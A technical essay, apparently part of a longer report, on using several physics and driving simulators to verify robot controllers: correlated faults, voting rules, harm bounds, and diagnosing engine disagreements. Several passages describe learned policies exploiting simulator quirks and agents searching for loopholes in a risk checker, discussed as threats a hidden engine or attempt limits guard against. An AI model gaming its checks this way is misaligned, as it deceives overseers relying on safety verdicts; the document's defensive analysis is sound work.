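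Four faulty programs are too few to establish independence, but the result suggests that a well-tested specification and a controlled process can keep overlap low. Cai and colleagues estimate that groups of three were 900 to 20,000 times more reliable than single programs. Their estimate seems too high, because they count each coincident failure in only one group of three, although any two programs belong to 32 such groups. Correcting the count still gives an improvement of about 460 times.

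### The repetition with coding agents

Writing a second engine used to be too expensive for most checkers. AI coding agents, which write and test software with little human help, could make it affordable. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with 23 language models in five agent systems. Each model had to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million further inputs.

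At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected by chance. Changing the programming language or the agent system didn't prevent this. Both programs had failures in 146 of the pairs written in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems.

Most of the overlap comes from one mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points are almost on a line, that circle can be enormous, while the smallest circle that contains them is only as wide as the distance between the outer two. Agents from several companies made this mistake.

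Majority voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed on an average of 387.44 inputs, and groups of three failed on 130.99. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, the average is about 173 for single programs and about 136 for groups of three. Most of the threefold improvement therefore came from outvoting one bad program, which better testing might also have caught.

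A simple explanation that fits the published figures is that about 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. A majority vote among three programs gets these inputs wrong if at least two of them come from the 18, which happens in about 31% of groups. That alone gives an average of 131 failures. If the failures were all false passes, the unanimity rule would get these inputs wrong only when all three programs came from the 18. This happens in about 5% of groups, so the average would fall to about 20, even though more than a third of the programs share the same mistake.

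The experiment suggests that a checker can't get an independent engine just by asking another company's model to write one. The models have probably learned from many of the same textbooks and public programs, perhaps including the source code of MuJoCo and Bullet. A physics engine is far larger than the missile program, so its rate of shared faults could be higher or lower. Models released since the experiment may make fewer mistakes, but nobody has shown that their remaining mistakes are less alike.

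Engineers can instruct agents to use different methods as well as different programming languages. One agent could write an engine that tests for contacts at fixed steps, and another could write one that computes the moment of contact, with neither allowed to look at existing engines. An engineer should then check the code for copied routines. Ron and colleagues didn't test this approach, because they let each agent choose its own algorithm. Assigning different methods would be a useful next experiment.

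### Measuring how much two engines overlap

A checker can measure overlap by running one product's reported bugs on another. For PhysX and MuJoCo, it would work like this:

1. Collect PhysX bug reports that include a scene or enough detail to build one, and confirm each bug in PhysX.
2. Rebuild the scenes in MuJoCo, keeping the situation that caused trouble but using MuJoCo's recommended settings.
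3. Record whether MuJoCo is right, makes the same error, makes a different error or can't run the scene.
4. Repeat the procedure in the other direction, with MuJoCo's bugs in PhysX.
5. Count separately the errors that would produce a false pass.

The two engines give different results in the scene where a heavy cube lands on a light one, but both might simulate a thin, fast-moving part incorrectly.

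If 4 of 40 reported PhysX bugs also cause a false pass in MuJoCo, the overlap among these bugs is 10%. If none do, the overlap among all PhysX bugs could still be as high as 7%, with 95% confidence. It could be higher still, because that limit assumes a random sample and people report only the bugs they notice. Measuring the overlap therefore can't replace tests on new scenes, but it can quickly show that a proposed second engine is a poor choice.

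The two directions can give very different results. In Knight and Leveson's data, program 20 failed on all 323 inputs where program 8 failed. Program 20 failed on 936 inputs in total, and program 8 was right on about two thirds of them. Under the unanimity rule, adding program 20 to program 8 would gain nothing, but adding program 8 to program 20 would remove most of program 20's errors.

For randomly chosen scenes with known outcomes, Bishop describes a dependency factor. It divides the observed rate of coincident failures by the rate that independence predicts:

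D = P(both wrong) / (P(A wrong) × P(B wrong))

A value of 1 means that the two fail independently. Applied to four pairs of Knight and Leveson's programs, each with one program from Virginia and one from Irvine, it gives:

| Programs | Failures of each | Expected together | Observed together | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 | About 1,070 |
| 7 and 14 | 71 and 1,368 | 0.1 | 71 | About 730 |
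| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 | 2.3 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 | 1.4 |

All these programmers worked from the same specification and on different sides of the country, but some pairs of programs failed almost independently, while in others one program failed on every input where its partner did. Anyone who chose a pair without measuring this overlap would have been relying on luck. A good choice must also take each engine's own error rate into account, since the failures of program 22, the least reliable of the 27, overlap little with those of program 6.

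Comparing only verdicts can exaggerate the dependence between engines, because of what Bishop calls error masking. Suppose a check returns "unsafe" if the arm presses too hard or the mug falls. When the arm presses too hard, both engines return "unsafe" whatever they calculate for the mug, so their errors about the mug affect the verdict only in runs where the force is acceptable.

Suppose the mug affects the verdict in one run in ten, and each engine independently gets the mug wrong in 10% of runs. Each engine's verdict is then wrong because of the mug in 1% of runs, and both are wrong in 0.1%. If the verdicts were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.01% of runs, so D is 10 even though the engines' errors about the mug are independent. The missile programs combine many conditions in this way, and Bishop suspects that they are close to the worst case. A checker should therefore record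 the force and the mug's position separately and calculate D for each.

### Counting related engines

Five engines may provide far fewer than five independent checks. Climate scientists have a similar problem, because institutes often build new climate models from parts of older ones. Researchers trace these relationships through the models' development history or similarities in their output, and some give closely related models less weight when averaging predictions.

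A simple way to count engines is to give every pair a similarity between 0 and 1, and each engine a similarity of 1 with itself. The effective number of engines is then

n_eff = n² / (sum of all similarities)

The sum includes each pair twice, once in each order. Five unrelated engines give 25/5 = 5, and five identical ones give 25/25 = 1.

Suppose a checker lists PhysX in SAPIEN, PhysX on a GPU, MuJoCo, MJX and Bullet, and estimates a similarity of 0.8 between the two forms of PhysX, 0.7 between MuJoCo and MJX, and 0.1 for every other pair. The sum is 9.6, so the five engines count as about 2.6. These similarities are illustrative guesses. Real ones should come from shared errors, because two good engines will agree on most scenes by both being right.

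The effective number of engines can show that a list is padded with related ones, but it doesn't give the chance of a false pass. Engines with a low average similarity can still all fail on the one movement that a search finds.

### A selection procedure

An organisation that already uses PhysX to check whether a robot can put a mug in a basket could choose a second engine as follows:

1. **List the hard inputs.** For this task, they include thin walls, a falling mug, small triangles and several contacts at once. Add any movement that a developer's search has favoured.

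2. **Remove close relatives.** Another SAPIEN release with the same PhysX code is of no use as a second engine. PhysX on a GPU uses different contact code but is still a relative. MuJoCo, Bullet and DART can stay on the list.

3. **Compare methods and settings.** Find out how each engine detects contact, separates overlapping bodies and calculates friction. Look for an engine whose method should work well on the inputs that are hard for PhysX. With default settings, MuJoCo and Bullet removed overlaps almost identically, so using both may add little for that problem.

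4. **Check each engine on its own.** Run scenes with known answers, such as a mug on a slope that should start to slide at a certain angle, and compare some robot movements with real trials. Reject an engine that does badly. Bishop stresses that diversity is no substitute for quality control.

5. **Build the scene again.** Have a second engineer weigh the mug, make the collision pieces and write the scenario from a plain description of the task. Resolve differences by measuring the real objects, because adjusting one scene to match the other would bring back shared errors.

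6. **Exchange bugs.** Run PhysX's known bugs in the proposed engine and that engine's bugs in PhysX. If both give a false pass on the same scene, look for the cause before going further.

7. **Test the hard inputs separately.** Report the number of joint false passes for thin walls, fast falls and each of the other groups. Then search for a movement that passes in both engines but fails in a real trial or a more accurate calculation. A low average over ordinary scenes can hide such a movement.

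8. **Choose the pair.** Prefer the engine that leaves the fewest joint false passes on hard inputs, provided that the organisation can live with its false alarms. Add a third engine only if it catches dangerous candidates that the first two miss.

9. **Repeat the comparison after changes.** A new release, a different time step or a new type of object can create an overlap that was not there before. Keep the exchanged bugs as a permanent test set, and add every new false pass to it.

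## Running a candidate in several engines and combining the verdicts

A checker using three engines needs a rule for cases where one fails a candidate and the other two pass it. Suppose, as before, that the engines err independently and each has a 0.1 chance of a false pass on an unsafe candidate. Each also has a 0.05 chance of a false alarm on a safe one. The unanimity rule requires three passes, the majority rule requires two, and the most lenient rule requires one. The last two columns apply each rule to 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are unsafe.

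| Rule | Chance of a false pass | Chance of a false alarm | Unsafe candidates accepted (of 50) | Safe candidates rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engine | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 | 48 |
| Unanimity | 0.001 | 0.143 | 0.05 | 135 |
| Majority | 0.028 | 0.007 | 1.4 | 7 |
| Any single pass | 0.271 | 0.0001 | 13.6 | 0.1 |

If all three engines must pass a candidate, one engine's error is enough to cause a false alarm, so the probability of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14. Under the majority rule, the check misses a danger when at least two engines miss it. Exactly two miss it with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and all three miss it with probability 0.001, for a total of 0.028.

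### When each rule is defensible

The majority rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single engine. Moving from majority to unanimity prevents 1.35 false passes in this example and adds about 129 false alarms, or roughly 95 for each false pass prevented. Unanimity is therefore the better rule if approving one unsafe robot is more than 95 times as bad as holding back a safe one. That judgment is easy to defend for a robot that works beside people, because a false alarm usually takes up some engineering time, while a false pass can lead to someone losing a hand. If half of the candidates are unsafe, the ratio falls to about 5 extra false alarms for each false pass prevented.

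A majority vote makes sense when wrongly accepting a candidate does about as much harm as wrongly rejecting one, and nobody is searching for candidates that exploit the engines. A research group comparing how many tasks its policies complete is in this position. Accepting a candidate that passes in any one engine can work early in development, when the aim is to discard only the candidates that fail in all of them. If this rule is used for final approval, it gives every developer the result they could otherwise get by looking for a lenient checker.

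Suppose a published bug guarantees an unsafe candidate a pass in one of the three engines. Under the majority rule, the candidate then needs only one more pass, which it gets with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. That is nearly twice the risk of using one engine without the bug. If all three engines must pass the candidate, the probability is 0.01.

The majority rule works better when a fault makes an engine reject safe candidates. If one engine always throws a correctly placed can out of its basket, unanimity rejects every safe candidate that triggers the fault, while the majority rule rejects about 10% of them. Unanimity is only practical if somebody investigates rejections, repairs the engine where necessary and runs the candidate again. Ignoring the engine that rejects a candidate would turn unanimity into a majority vote.

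The advantage of unanimity also shrinks when engines share errors. The common cause assumed earlier makes all three engines miss the danger with probability 0.02. The chance of a false pass is then 0.0205 under unanimity and 0.0385 under the majority rule. The majority rule therefore passes unsafe candidates about twice as often as unanimity, compared with 28 times as often if errors are independent. If false alarms stay independent, unanimity now raises about 143 extra false alarms for each false pass it prevents.

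The outcome of a majority vote can depend on whether the votes are counted for the overall verdict or for each requirement. Suppose the specification limits the arm's force and requires the mug to stay upright. Engine A reports too much force, engine B reports a fallen mug, and engine C reports no violation. A vote on the overall verdict rejects the candidate, because two of the three verdicts are "unsafe". A vote on each requirement accepts it, because the force is acceptable in two engines and the mug stays upright in two. A checker who uses the majority rule has to choose between these methods before seeing any results. If acceptance must be unanimous, both methods reject the candidate.

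### Averages and worst cases

Some checks estimate a probability of harm instead of returning a yes or no. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for using several world models as either a distribution or a set. A distribution gives each model a weight, so a checker can average the predictions. A set has no weights, so the specification has to hold in every model.

How to combine the verdicts depends on the kind of uncertainty the checker faces. People can express Bayesian uncertainty as probabilities, but they have no good basis for doing so with Knightian uncertainty. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person's behaviour as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check each one.

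The two approaches can give very different answers. Suppose three engines predict how likely a robot is to spill hot coffee on somebody during a shift:

| Engine | Weight | Predicted chance of harm | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.5% | 0.3 points |
| B | 35% | 1% | 0.35 points |
| C | 5% | 40% | 2 points |

The weighted average of the engines' predicted harm rates is 2.65%, so the robot passes if the limit is 3%. Engine C predicts harm in 40% of shifts but adds only 2 percentage points to the average, because its weight is 5%. If the worst case across the engines is used instead of the average, the rate is Engine C's 40% and the robot fails.

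The average is a reasonable estimate if the weights are right, but it hides how the harm would be distributed. If C is correct about the coffee, it is correct about every robot of this type. The average risk is 2.65% per robot, but a buyer of 1,000 robots faces a 95% chance that almost nothing happens and a 5% chance that about 400 of them spill coffee on somebody during the first shift. Using the worst case accounts for that possibility, but it lets anyone block every candidate by adding an absurdly pessimistic model to the set.

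Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a bound on harm that includes pessimistic models only while they remain plausible. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, and no one knows which. The others may outvote that member, but the committee's highest prediction of harm can't be lower than the correct prediction.

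A theory's posterior weight combines its prior weight (how plausible it was before any data) with how well it predicted the observations. Bengio and colleagues use these weights in three bounds on the true probability of harm.

The first assumes that every observation is an independent draw from the same source. It uses the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. In the example, that is C, with 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, so the bound is C's prediction of 40%. The bound holds once there is enough data, but the checker can't tell from the result how much is enough.

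A robot that changes its behaviour as it learns doesn't produce independent data of this kind. For such cases, the second bound holds at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

true harm ≤ largest (weight × predicted harm) / (δ × prior weight of the true theory)

If the three engines started with equal weights and δ is 0.05, the bound is 0.02 / (0.05 × 1/3) = 1.2, which is useless here because a probability can't exceed 1. Bengio and colleagues warn that this can happen.

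Their third bound is more useful. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at all times. The largest prediction of harm in the set is then an upper bound. For three engines with equal prior weights and δ of 0.05, α must be just under 1/60, or about 1.7%. Engine C has a weight of 5%, so it stays in the set, and its prediction of 40% is the bound. If further trials push C's weight below about 1.7%, C drops out and the bound falls to 1%.

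Bengio and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown average rewards. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and ends. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 choices for each setting, with a guardrail that blocked options whose estimated risk was too high. When α was very small, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward, while an α close to 1 blocked little and led to frequent explosions. A guardrail that used the weighted average prevented explosions when the permitted risk was low but allowed many when it was higher.

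The game has 1,024 possible reward patterns, each equally likely at the start. A 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 0.00005, far smaller than for three engines. A short list of engines is easier to work with but less likely to include the correct one.

### If no engine in the set is right

All three bounds require the true theory to have some prior weight. Physics engines don't strictly meet this condition, because they all simplify contact. An engine that predicts one exact trajectory would also lose all its weight at the first measurement that differed even slightly. The checker therefore has to add an assumed spread of errors to each engine's prediction, and the weights depend on that assumption.

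Bengio and colleagues briefly consider the case where the set doesn't include the true theory. With independent data, the weight moves to the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, which measures how poorly a theory predicts the observations on average. This doesn't bound the harm, because an engine can predict ordinary arm movements better than the other engines, gain almost all the weight and still be wrong about the rare movement that injures somebody.

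Using the worst result from the three engines can fail too. If all three miss a brief collision between the arm and a person's hand, they may all predict zero harm, so the maximum is also zero. Strictly, the check then shows only that the candidate meets the specification in those three programs.

The worst prediction from any engine is still an upper limit on the real harm under a weaker condition, that at least one engine predicts at least as much harm as the candidate would really cause. That engine doesn't have to be accurate in general, so it makes sense to include one that is deliberately pessimistic about the main danger. If a mug might slip, for example, one engine could set friction to the lowest plausible value. The pessimistic engine would cause extra false alarms, and it wouldn't help against a danger nobody had thought of.

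### Tests of driving software in several simulators

Researchers who test driving software have tried several ways of combining simulators. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, introduced "digital siblings", two general-purpose simulators that together stand in for an expensive, accurate simulator of one particular car. Their siblings were BeamNG and Udacity. They tested three neural networks that keep a car in its lane, each in one version for ordinary simulator images and another for images that software had altered to look like photographs. The method has four steps:

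1. A search looks for difficult roads in each simulator separately.
2. Every road that the search found in one simulator also runs in the other.
3. The method groups the roads by number of bends and sharpest curve. For each group, it calculates how often the car leaves its lane in each simulator.
4. It multiplies the two failure rates.

The team compared the results with those from a third simulator, a digital copy of the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale self-driving model car. In four of the six cases, the combined failure rate correlated better with failures in the third simulator than the rate from either BeamNG or Udacity alone. For the Dave-2 network with ordinary images, the correlation was 0.71 for the combined rate, 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity.

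BeamNG's failure rates correlated better with the Donkey simulator's than Udacity's did in five of the six cases, even though Udacity and Donkey both run on Unity. Sharing an engine therefore doesn't seem to have given Udacity an unfair advantage as a predictor.

With digital siblings, each search can spend much of its time on roads that cause trouble in only one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) presents MultiSim, which avoids this by running every road in two simulators during a single search. It scores a road on how far the car strays from the centre of the lane in each simulator, how much those two distances differ, and how much the road differs from earlier ones. The search therefore favours roads on which the car strays equally far in both simulators.

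The study used three simulators (BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey) and three lane-keeping systems. DAVE-2 is a convolutional network, ViT is a transformer, and TCP combines the camera image with a planned path. Each search used up to six hours of simulation, or three and a half for TCP. The researchers then reran a sample of the failures five times each in the simulator that the search had not used. A failure counted as valid only if the car left its lane all five times. If a search had used only one simulator, the failure had to recur in both of the others.

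On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim reported were valid, slightly more than the 65% for digital siblings. The figure for a single simulator was 47%, but part of that gap comes from MultiSim's design, because it reports only roads that have already failed in two simulators.

The averages also hide large differences between pairs. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only 25% for TCP. BeamNG and Udacity reached 80% for TCP but 55% for DAVE-2. No pair was best for every system, so a pair that works well for one controller may not suit another. The team suggests that the best pair depends on whether a system fails mainly because of its steering or because of what it sees, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

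A single simulator was not always worse at finding failures. For DAVE-2, a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair of simulators, but also many invalid ones. Adding the second simulator mostly reduced the number of invalid failures. This helps engineers who have to review the results, but it doesn't mean that the pair detected dangers Udacity had missed.

The searches took about 1,395 hours of computing, and confirming more than 6,000 failures took just over 25 hours more. Sorokin and colleagues recommend that researchers who search in one simulator rerun at least their final failures in a second.

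None of these failures was confirmed in a real car on a road. "Valid" means only that a failure recurs in all three simulators. The label would therefore include a failure caused by a mistake that all three share, and exclude a real weakness that appears only in BeamNG.

### Failures that only one engine reports

Digital siblings and MultiSim look for failures that simulators agree on. This suits software testers, who want to give developers faults worth fixing and lose time on each one that is only a quirk of the simulator. A safety check has to avoid approving a dangerous candidate, so it must act on a failure even if only one engine reports it.

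If a safety check adopted the testers' rule and rejected a candidate only when it failed in every engine, a candidate would need to pass in only one, so each added engine would make a false pass more likely.

Multiplying failure rates has a similar effect. Suppose a car leaves its lane in 90% of runs in one simulator and 10% in the other. The product is 9%, lower than either. Biagiola and colleagues call this method conservative because it avoids reporting failures that won't recur. For a safety check, the conservative figure would be the higher rate, 90%.

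The requirement of five failures in five runs would also have to change. A car that leaves the road in 80% of runs will do so in all five only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A tester can accept losing the other two thirds because the search will find more failures. In a safety check, even one failure in five runs should be a reason to stop and investigate.

Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict, from a road's shape, whether BeamNG and Donkey would disagree. MultiSim then skipped roads with a predicted chance of disagreement above 70%. For TCP, this raised the share of valid failures from 26% to 44%. For DAVE-2, the predicted disagreements lay between the types of road the car could handle and those it couldn't.

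A safety check should do the opposite and run these cases first, since a small engine error is most likely to change the verdict near that boundary. The team had already built a version of MultiSim that searches for disagreements, which they used to collect training data for the classifier. A checker could use such a search to find where its engines differ before any developer does.

A failure in only one engine doesn't prove that the candidate is dangerous. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* found that engines sometimes report contacts that don't exist. Acting on the failure means holding the candidate back until someone finds out which engine is wrong. If nobody can, the candidate stays rejected.

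### Keeping one engine out of the search

A developer who can use all of a checker's engines can search for a candidate that exploits all of them. Ordinary training can also produce a candidate that exploits a single engine. In *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026), some policies that learned to operate jointed objects succeeded by exploiting peculiarities of the simulator, even though the objects moved in physically implausible ways.

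Hiding one engine from a developer's search makes an unsafe candidate less likely to pass all the engines. Suppose the search tries 1,000 unsafe candidates, and each of three engines independently has a 10% chance of wrongly passing each one. If the search can use all three engines, the chance that at least one candidate passes all of them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it can use only two, it will almost certainly find a candidate that passes both, but the third engine has only a 10% chance of wrongly passing that candidate.

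This advantage disappears if the developer can keep submitting. If ten unsafe candidates each pass the first two engines, there is about a 65% chance that the third wrongly passes at least one of them. The checker therefore has to count and limit attempts, and should reveal as little as possible about why a candidate failed.

In *SimEX* (2026), an AI coding agent uses MuJoCo to develop robot programs for scanning barcodes and moving plates. The researchers then evaluate the programs in Isaac Sim, whose code and internal state the agent can't inspect. The two simulators differ in their contact solvers, object files, rendering and parameters.

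Isaac Sim takes the place of a real robot in this experiment, so the agent receives the simulator's camera images and task results and uses them to repair its programs. A single trial followed by one repair can improve performance sharply. The researchers want this, but it would be a problem for a safety check, because once a developer starts to learn from the hidden engine's results, that engine becomes part of the search.

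Bengio and colleagues raise a related open question, which is how to make sure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the program that estimates its risk. A hidden engine makes loopholes harder to find but doesn't remove them. Only a few engines are popular, so a developer may guess which one the checker has kept back. The checker can make guessing less useful by choosing the hidden engine at random for each submission and keeping its own scenes and parameter values private.

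A developer can test whether a candidate depends on one engine before submitting it. *UniLab* (2026) describes a suitable protocol for two engines, MuJoCoUni and MotrixSim. For each task, the researchers train one policy in each engine, then run both policies in both engines for 100 episodes without further training. They keep the reward settings from training, so a change in a policy's score comes from the change of engine.

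Running each policy in both engines helps explain a drop in the score. If both policies do worse in MotrixSim, the task may be harder there. If each policy does best in the engine it trained in, both have probably adapted to their own engine's peculiarities.

### How often to cross-check

Running every candidate in every engine is the safest choice, but it can take a lot of compute. How much of that compute a checker can save depends on what happens after approval.

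If a robot carries out each plan as soon as it is approved, the plan must pass every engine before approval. Under the unanimity rule, the checker can save time by running the fastest engine first, because one failure is enough to reject a plan. If that engine rejects 900 of 1,000 plans, the second engine has to run only 100. The checker should still occasionally send a few rejected plans to the second engine to detect the first engine's false alarms.

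During development, a sample may be enough to check whether the engines broadly agree. If 300 random candidates that passed in one engine all pass in another, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such candidates would fail there. But sampling doesn't protect anyone from a particular candidate, since a 5% sample leaves about 95% of the false passes unexamined. The team could add candidates with known trouble spots, such as thin walls or fast falls, but should report those results separately because they are not a random sample.

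A classifier can help decide which cases need a second engine. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) combines a fast, simple driving simulator with a slow, detailed one. It first runs a set of scenarios in both and trains a classifier to predict whether the verdicts will agree. During the search for failures, it runs a scenario only in the fast simulator if the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence, and otherwise only in the detailed one.

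Compared with a search using only the detailed simulator, this method found on average 2.1 times as many failures that the detailed simulator confirmed, with 31% fewer detailed runs. Sorokin and colleagues consider it worse for the fast simulator to miss a failure than to report a spurious one, because a missed failure is a real problem that the search never finds.

The team sets the required confidence with the Youden index, which gives equal weight to the classifier's two error rates. A safety check should require more confidence before skipping the second engine, because if the classifier wrongly predicts that the engines will agree, the second engine never runs and a false pass goes unnoticed. The classifier also learns from scenarios spread across the whole range, so it may be least reliable on the unusual ones that an intensive search reaches.

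Checking only the final candidate can be enough when development produces a single controller that a company will install in many robots. That controller should run through every scenario in every engine, including the hidden one. Testing it only on scenarios that were difficult in the first engine would miss those that the engine wrongly made easy. A sensible developer will have cross-checked earlier versions in the other engines, because a failure at this stage is expensive. If the developer changes the controller after seeing the result, the new version counts as a new candidate and another attempt.

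## Finding out why engines disagree

When one engine passes a candidate and another fails it, the candidate stays on hold until somebody finds the cause. An organisation that cross-checks regularly will have to investigate these disagreements often.

### How often verdicts differ

The most recent figures come from the SimFusion study, in which Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 driving scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator to train their classifier. The two simulators' verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and in 62.3% for another, FrenetiX.

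Most of these matches were scenarios in which nothing went wrong, so the overall agreement rate hides how much the simulators disagreed about failures. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. Among scenarios that failed in at least one, the verdicts matched only about 7% of the time for Autoware Mini and 4% for FrenetiX.

It is less clear which simulator was more lenient. Sorokin and colleagues write that the simple simulator missed failures more often than it reported false ones, but their precision and recall figures imply the opposite. They also took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator during the search and ran them in the detailed one, where 20% failed in the emergency-braking task and 16% in FrenetiX's highway task.

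The simple simulators leave out a lot by design, such as realistic sensors. But Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) found in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* that two detailed commercial simulators can disagree too. They compared PreScan and Pro-SiVIC using PeVi, a camera-based system that warns drivers about pedestrians but doesn't brake. The scene was deliberately simple, with one car on a straight street and one pedestrian crossing from the right.

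In each simulator, the team ran 40 searches of 150 minutes for collisions and near misses, varying the speeds and the pedestrian's position and direction. This produced 400 scenarios per simulator. A scenario counted as unsafe if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and PeVi had not detected them. The team then ran each set in the other simulator:

| Scenarios found in | Unsafe there | Still unsafe in the other | Safe there | Unsafe in the other | Verdicts changed |
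|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 | 171 | 38 | 189 of 400 (47%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 | 164 | 0 | 24 of 400 (6%) |

The first searches found almost the same share of unsafe scenarios, 57% in PreScan and 59% in Pro-SiVIC, so comparing totals would have suggested that the simulators agreed. Someone who had searched only in Pro-SiVIC would also have thought them nearly interchangeable. The rate of disagreement depends on which simulator the scenarios come from, so a checker should run each simulator's scenarios in the other. The percentages are out of date because they describe software from 2018 and 2019.

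### When one simulator disagrees with itself

Some disagreements between engines aren't about the engines at all, because the same scenario can pass and then fail in one simulator with nothing changed. Software testers call such a test flaky. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran each test ten times in five setups. They used 1,000 random tests per setup, or 100 for the slow Transfuser. The table gives the requirement on which verdicts changed most often:

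| Simulator and driving system | Requirement | Tests with changing verdicts | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | Distance from fixed objects | 16% | 1.5 min |
| CARLA, Pylot | Distance from other vehicles | 6% | 5.6 min |
| CARLA, Transfuser | Staying in lane | 40% | 12 min |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | Distance from other vehicles | 74% | 2 min |
| BeamNG, same driver on an empty road | Staying in lane | 1% | 1 min |

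With BeamNG's driver in traffic, running each of 1,000 tests once revealed lane-keeping failures in 240. Running each test ten times revealed failures in 669, so a checker who ran each test only once would have accepted most of the dangerous scenarios. The verdict also changed between runs in 669 tests, which suggests that every test that failed at least once also passed at least once.

Amini and colleagues argue that when runs of the same test give different results, testers should investigate the differences instead of discarding them as glitches. They watched videos of 40 tests with varying results and found only one with a physically impossible run, in which the street disappeared from under the car. In nine of the 40, the car hit another vehicle in some runs but not in others.

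Some simulators vary more between runs than others. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA and none were in MetaDrive. Repeatable results make diagnosis easier, but they can still be wrong.

### From a disagreement to its cause

Diagnosis should begin with repeated runs in each engine, because a difference between engines means little if either engine's own results vary by as much. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) measured the positions of cars and pedestrians in repeated CARLA runs and found deviations from the mean of up to 59 cm. The variation stayed within the permitted limit only if the computer ran at no more than 75% of its capacity and the simulation stopped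 at the first collision. An engineer should therefore record the computer's load along with the result.

Ten runs may not be enough. A candidate that fails in 10% of runs has about a 35% chance of passing ten in a row, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Fixing the random seed helps with only some of the variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) distinguishes randomness in the tested program's algorithm from variation in the infrastructure, which can arise when a robot's programs exchange messages while the simulator runs.

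If the difference between engines is clearly larger than this variation, the engineer should confirm that both are running the same scenario. The engineer should read masses, friction, starting positions and time steps from the running engines, because a scene file shows only the requested values. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA doesn't record how many pedestrians and other vehicles it actually placed in the scene. If three cars are missing from one simulator, that alone could explain why the candidate passed there.

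Timing errors are harder to see. In the comparison by Borg and colleagues, PeVi and PreScan exchanged data in step, but Pro-SiVIC broadcast its messages every 40 ms whether or not PeVi was ready. About one message in five was lost, which left gaps of 80 ms. A car at 72 km/h travels 1.6 m in 80 ms, compared with 0.8 m in 40 ms. The team ran every Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common result. They concluded that the lost messages hadn't affected that result, but the worst of the 20 also matters for a safety check.

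The length of a time step can have a similar effect. In the SimFusion study, CARLA advanced in steps of 0.15 seconds. A car at 50 km/h moves about 2 m per step, and the emergency-braking test counted a failure if the car came closer than 1 m to the pedestrian. A simulator that records positions more often could record a closer approach even if the car moved identically. Sorokin and colleagues compared the paths of moving objects in both simulators before trusting the test results, which is a good way to find such mismatches.

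Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's experiment shows why this step is necessary. In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* (2020), they trained controllers in one engine and ran them in another. When one method learned to balance a pole in MuJoCo, it scored an average of 199 out of 200 there and 130 in Bullet. When it learned in Bullet, it scored 153 there but only 2 in MuJoCo. They chose tasks that already had versions in several engines, so part of the drop may come from differences between the versions rather than the physics.

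Once the scenarios match, the engineer changes one parameter at a time, as the SimuGuard team did to trace the PhysX fault. The time step is a good place to start. If shorter steps bring the engines' results closer together, the coarse steps probably caused the disagreement. If shorter steps make no difference, the engineer tests friction and contact softness next. Sometimes no single change explains the gap because two parameters interact, and the engineer has to try changing parameters in pairs. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* lists such interactions among the difficulties of testing in CARLA.

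Comparing several measurements from the same run can help narrow down why simulators disagree. In Borg and colleagues' scenarios, the pedestrian's smallest distance from PeVi's warning area usually differed by less than 1 m between simulators. But the smallest time to collision, which the simulated sensor calculates, differed by more than 3.5 seconds in 195 of the 400 scenarios from Pro-SiVIC. This suggests the sensors were the cause, though the pedestrians also moved differently. PreScan's male pedestrian swung his arms, while Pro-SiVIC's female pedestrian pumped hers like a sprinter.

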